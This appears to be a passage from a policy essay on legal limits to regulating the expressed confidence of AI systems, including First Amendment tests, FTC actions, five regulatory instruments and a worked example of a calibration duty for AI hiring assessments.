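European lawmakers have considerable freedom to write such a rule. EU law gives companies a right to conduct business, but Wachter and colleagues note that governments can limit this right in the public interest, and that the EU's Court of Justice accepted restrictions on marketing wine as "easily digestible".

In the United States, the First Amendment restricts laws that limit or compel speech, but how much it protects a chatbot's output is unsettled. The best-known case is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, in which a mother sued the maker of an AI character chat app after her 14-year-old son died. On 21 May 2025, Judge Anne Conway refused to dismiss the mother's claims on First Amendment grounds, according to Akin Gump's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot* (2025). Courthouse News quotes the judge as saying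 the companies had failed to explain "why words strung together by an LLM are speech".

However, the Free Speech Center reports that in the ruling Conway was only "not prepared" to hold that the output was speech "at this stage", and that she allowed the company to assert its users' right to receive it. The case later settled, and Columbia Journalism Review's *Does AI have speech rights?* (2026) found in July that courts had not yet given definitive guidance.

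Other courts have been more sympathetic to AI companies. Davis+Gilbert's *Are AI Chatbots Protected by the First Amendment?* contrasts Garcia with a Georgia state ruling that suggested chatbot output could be expressive speech. Federal courts in California in 2025 and Hawaii in 2026 protected AI-generated political speech, but those cases concerned people who used AI to express their own views. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports that a victim's widow is contesting OpenAI's free-speech defence in a suit over a shooting at Florida State University.

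The risk of abuse by governments is a serious reason to protect chatbots' output. Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* reports the argument that, without protection, a government could allow chatbots to produce only text that recognises two genders. A government could similarly abuse a power to regulate tone, for instance by requiring models to sound doubtful about claims that officials dislike.

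The ACLU (2026), a civil liberties group, makes a distinction that would allow a narrow rule. It regards a developer's choices about content and tone as editorial decisions, much like a newspaper's, but treats the use of AI to make decisions about jobs, credit or housing as conduct, which governments can regulate. It cites *Mobley v. Workday*, in which a federal court let a man pursue a discrimination claim after he was rejected for more than 100 jobs with employers that used Workday's screening tools.

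An AI-written assessment of an applicant falls on both sides of this line, because its tone is a choice about text and its purpose is to inform a decision. The most helpful comparison may be the Fair Credit Reporting Act, which the ACLU also cites and courts have repeatedly upheld. The FTC has used the law against tenant-screening companies over inaccurate reports, some of which wrongly linked applicants to criminal records. A report that greatly overstates the evidence against an applicant can harm her in much the same way as one that gets a fact wrong. A duty that covers only reports about identifiable people, written for use in decisions about them, would therefore have a better chance in court than a rule on how all chatbots talk.

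### Can the government make a company disclose uncertainty?

A company's lawyers would probably also describe a rule on uncertainty as compelled speech. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, explain that courts choose among three tests:

- **Strict scrutiny** is the default when a law dictates what someone must say. The law must be narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and few laws survive.
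- **The Central Hudson test** applies to commercial speech. The government needs a substantial interest, and the law must directly advance it without being more extensive than necessary.
- **The Zauderer test** is the most lenient. It allows the government to require purely factual and uncontroversial statements that are reasonably related to a substantial interest and not unduly burdensome.

The test case is a California law, AB 2013, which requires AI developers to publish summaries of their training data. Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block the law, and on 4 March 2026 a federal judge refused to block it. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, quotes his reasoning that the summaries are commercial speech because they help the public decide whether to use a model or "rely on information produced by" it. But he applied the Central Hudson test, which is harder for a law to pass than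 the alternative, and warned that xAI might still win. The appeal court heard the case on 18 November and had published no decision by 28 November, according to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026).

If information about training data helps people decide whether to rely on a model, calibration results should help them considerably more. Sokhansanj and Arnold advise legislators to require facts instead of judgements. A disclosure such as "Of the statements this system presented as near certain, 81% proved right" is largely factual, though a company could dispute what counts as near certain. A label that read "This assessment may be unreliable" would make the company criticise its own product in the government's words. Courts have struck down required cancer warnings about the chemicals acrylamide and glyphosate because scientists disagreed about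 the risk.

States face a further obstacle from the federal government. In December 2025, an executive order told the FTC to explain when federal law overrides state laws that require "alterations to the truthful outputs of AI models", as quoted in Tech Policy Press' *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction*. The FTC responded on 1 July 2026 with a proposed policy statement. In announcing it, the FTC (2026) argued that companies may deceive consumers if they distort outputs to pursue undisclosed ideological aims, and that federal law overrides conflicting state laws. Its main example was Colorado's AI law, whose revised version takes effect in January 2027, according to PPC Land's *FTC move could force Colorado to rewrite new AI bias law*.

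Critics dispute both steps of this argument. EPIC (2026), a privacy group, replies that the FTC has no authority to override state laws and has not shown that complying with them deceives anyone. *Truth Isn't a Factory Setting* (2026), a commentary by the law firm ZwillGen, objects that the proposal is wrong about how companies build AI systems and what "accurate" means.

A state rule on expressed confidence should be easier to defend against the FTC's theory than Colorado's law is. If a system estimates a 70% chance of pneumonia but states the diagnosis without qualification, requiring it to show the 70% makes the output more truthful. Reed Smith's *FTC proposes policy prohibiting deceptive steering of AI products and services* quotes the proposal's position that consumers reasonably expect AI systems to aim for "truthful and accurate outputs", and hiding a system's uncertainty arguably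 violates that expectation. The federal government also requires the models it buys to acknowledge some kinds of uncertainty, so it would have difficulty objecting to such a rule in principle. A rule requiring a hedge on every output would be harder to defend, because many of the hedges would cast doubt on true, well-supported statements.

### Five instruments

Lawmakers could act on expressed confidence in at least five ways.

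| Instrument | Who must comply | How it is checked | Evidence for it | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing calibration results | Provider | An auditor repeats the tests on new cases | Researchers can measure calibration well, but there is little evidence that publishing it helps reviewers | Test cases are easier than real ones, or reviewers never see the results |
| Usability tests with real reviewers | Provider, with reviewers from deployers | An authority inspects the method and repeats some tests | Planted errors reveal overreliance that checklists miss | Reviewers try harder in a test, or a model update makes it out of date |
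| Limit on overreliance | Provider for the design, deployer for working conditions | An authority plants errors and counts how many reviewers accept | Researchers can measure overreliance, but no experiment supports a particular limit | Vendors hedge everything, or useful systems fail |
| Prescribed wording | Provider | An authority searches the outputs | Wording changes how much people rely on an answer | Reviewers stop noticing, or the approved phrase accompanies a bad estimate |
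| Liability for misleading certainty | Provider, and a deployer that changes the wording | A court examines logs and hears experts | Little evidence about its effect on wording | Victims can't prove causation, or vendors hedge defensively |

Publishing calibration results is probably the cheapest option and the least vulnerable to a First Amendment challenge. It works by informing buyers. A hospital could compare two vendors before signing a contract, but only if both had tested their systems on the same cases. A recruiter reviewing applications is unlikely to look up the figures.

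Usability tests measure reviewers' behaviour directly, but they are expensive, and a small vendor might struggle to find enough specialists. The vendor also has an interest in recruiting unusually careful reviewers. Deployers could supply the reviewers instead, preferably including some who are at the end of a shift.

A limit on overreliance is hard to set, although it sounds stricter than a duty to test. Suppose reviewers may accept at most 30% of planted errors. If a system's true rate is exactly 30%, a test with 100 independent errors will usually give a result between 21% and 39%, so about half the systems that just meet the standard would fail by chance.

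Lawmakers might set a relative limit, requiring that reviewers do no worse with the system than without it on the cases it gets wrong. The knee-scan system would have failed this test and could have been banned, even though clinicians were much more accurate with it overall. Lawmakers should therefore combine any limit on overreliance with a measure of how well reviewers do overall.

Prescribed wording suits a stable group of trained readers, such as the officials who read American intelligence reports. The rule can define "likely", but it can't guarantee that the system's estimate is accurate. It also leaves vendors the least freedom to adapt to different users and is the easiest of the five forms to challenge as compelled speech.

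Plaintiffs are already trying to hold AI developers liable in court. Tyler Tone (2026), in *How does the First Amendment govern liability for AI?*, cites a count of nearly 100 cases, including one by a Florida pastor who blames ChatGPT's medical advice for a pulmonary embolism. Tone, who writes for the free-speech group FIRE, thinks most claims about general information should fail. He relies on *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons*, in which two people trusted a mushroom encyclopedia and became so ill that they needed liver transplants. The court held that the ideas in a book are not a product and that the publisher had no duty to check them. Tone also compares a chatbot's advice to a stranger's, which adults can accept or reject.

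That comparison is reasonable for someone who asks a chatbot about a leaking roof. It fits a recruiter much less well, because her employer chose the software and expects her to use it, and an applicant harmed by its advice never sees that advice. Tone accepts that courts recognise a duty of care in some professional relationships, and quotes a law professor who makes an exception for speakers who give some kind of warranty. A vendor that sells software specifically for assessing applicants, and promises that it works, is closer to those exceptions than a publisher of mushroom guides.

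Regulators can also bring cases. Sayyed (2026) lists FTC actions against DoNotPay, IntelliVision, Evolv Technologies and Workado over claims about AI performance. Steptoe's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws* observes that the July proposal would extend deception law from what companies claim about their products to how they design their models. If courts accepted that extension, the FTC might be able to act against a vendor that deliberately tuned its model to sound surer than its results justified.

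However, liability for misleading certainty could easily lead vendors to make claims that are harder to test. A court can test "95% certain" against the system's record, but "a strong candidate" is much harder to test. If only the number can get a vendor into trouble, the vendor will delete it, as the FDA's 2022 guidance encouraged makers of clinical software to do. To prevent this, liability would have to cover words as well.

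### A one-sentence duty, applied to a job applicant

A duty for hiring systems, which the AI Act classes as high-risk, could read:

> The provider of an AI system that assesses job applicants must ensure that each statement likely to affect the employer's decision sounds about as certain to recruiters as the provider's tests of similar statements justify. The regulator sets how large a difference is allowed.

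Suppose a woman applies to manage a shift in a warehouse. She writes in her CV that she "coordinated a team of eight during a store refit" but gives no dates. The AI system writes, "The applicant lacks the management experience this role requires." A recruiter who has 60 applications to read rejects her.

To decide whether the sentence breaches the duty, an inspector needs three things. The first is the log of what the recruiter saw. The second is evidence of how recruiters understand the sentence, so the provider shows it to 30 of them and asks how likely it is to be true. Their average answer is 90%. The third is a set of test results for other statements in which the system inferred a lack of experience from an ambiguous line. The provider has checked 200 of these against what applicants later showed in structured interviews, and 124 (62%) were right.

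The gap is 28 percentage points, which is a breach if the regulator's margin is 10 points. Chance alone is unlikely to explain the breach, because the true figure for such statements probably lies between 55% and 69%, and even 69% would leave a gap of 21 points.

The provider could comply by having the system write: "The CV does not show clearly whether the applicant has managed people. It mentions coordinating eight people during a refit, but not for how long." If recruiters take this to mean about a 60% chance that she lacks the experience, this is within the margin. The wording also gives them an obvious question to ask her.

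Excessive caution can breach the duty too. Suppose the system copies the applicant's dates of employment correctly 99% of the time but adds "this may be inaccurate" to each one, and recruiters conclude that the dates are only 75% likely to be right. The gap is 24 points, and the provider has to remove the warning.

The inspector doesn't have to prove that the recruiter believed the sentence or that the applicant would have got the job. Suing for damages would be much harder for the applicant. Wachter and colleagues, discussing the EU liability proposals of the time, explained in 2024 that claimants would have to prove fault, a link between the fault and the output, and a link between the output and the damage. Suppose a fair assessment would have given her a 50% chance of an interview, and one interviewee in eight gets the job. She has lost about a 6% chance of being hired, so few lawyers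 would take the case.

The duty works only if the provider has to produce the evidence. A provider that has never tested statements like the one in dispute can't show that its wording is justified, and the regulator should treat that as a breach. An employer that adds its own instruction, such as "be decisive", should take over responsibility for the result.

The word "similar" is the weakest part of the draft, because a provider could group the doubtful inference about management experience with thousands of correctly copied job titles and report that its statements are right 95% of the time. To prevent this, the regulator would have to separate at least three kinds of statement: details copied from the application, inferences from it, and predictions about how the applicant would perform.

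Predictions are the hardest to test. If the system writes "She would struggle to lead a team" and the employer rejects her, nobody will find out whether the prediction was right. An employer that hires 20 of 200 applicants sees only how those 20 perform, and they are mostly people the system favoured. A provider with no other evidence about the remaining 180 has no basis for sounding certain about them, so it would have to leave out such predictions or tell the recruiter that it has never been able to check them.
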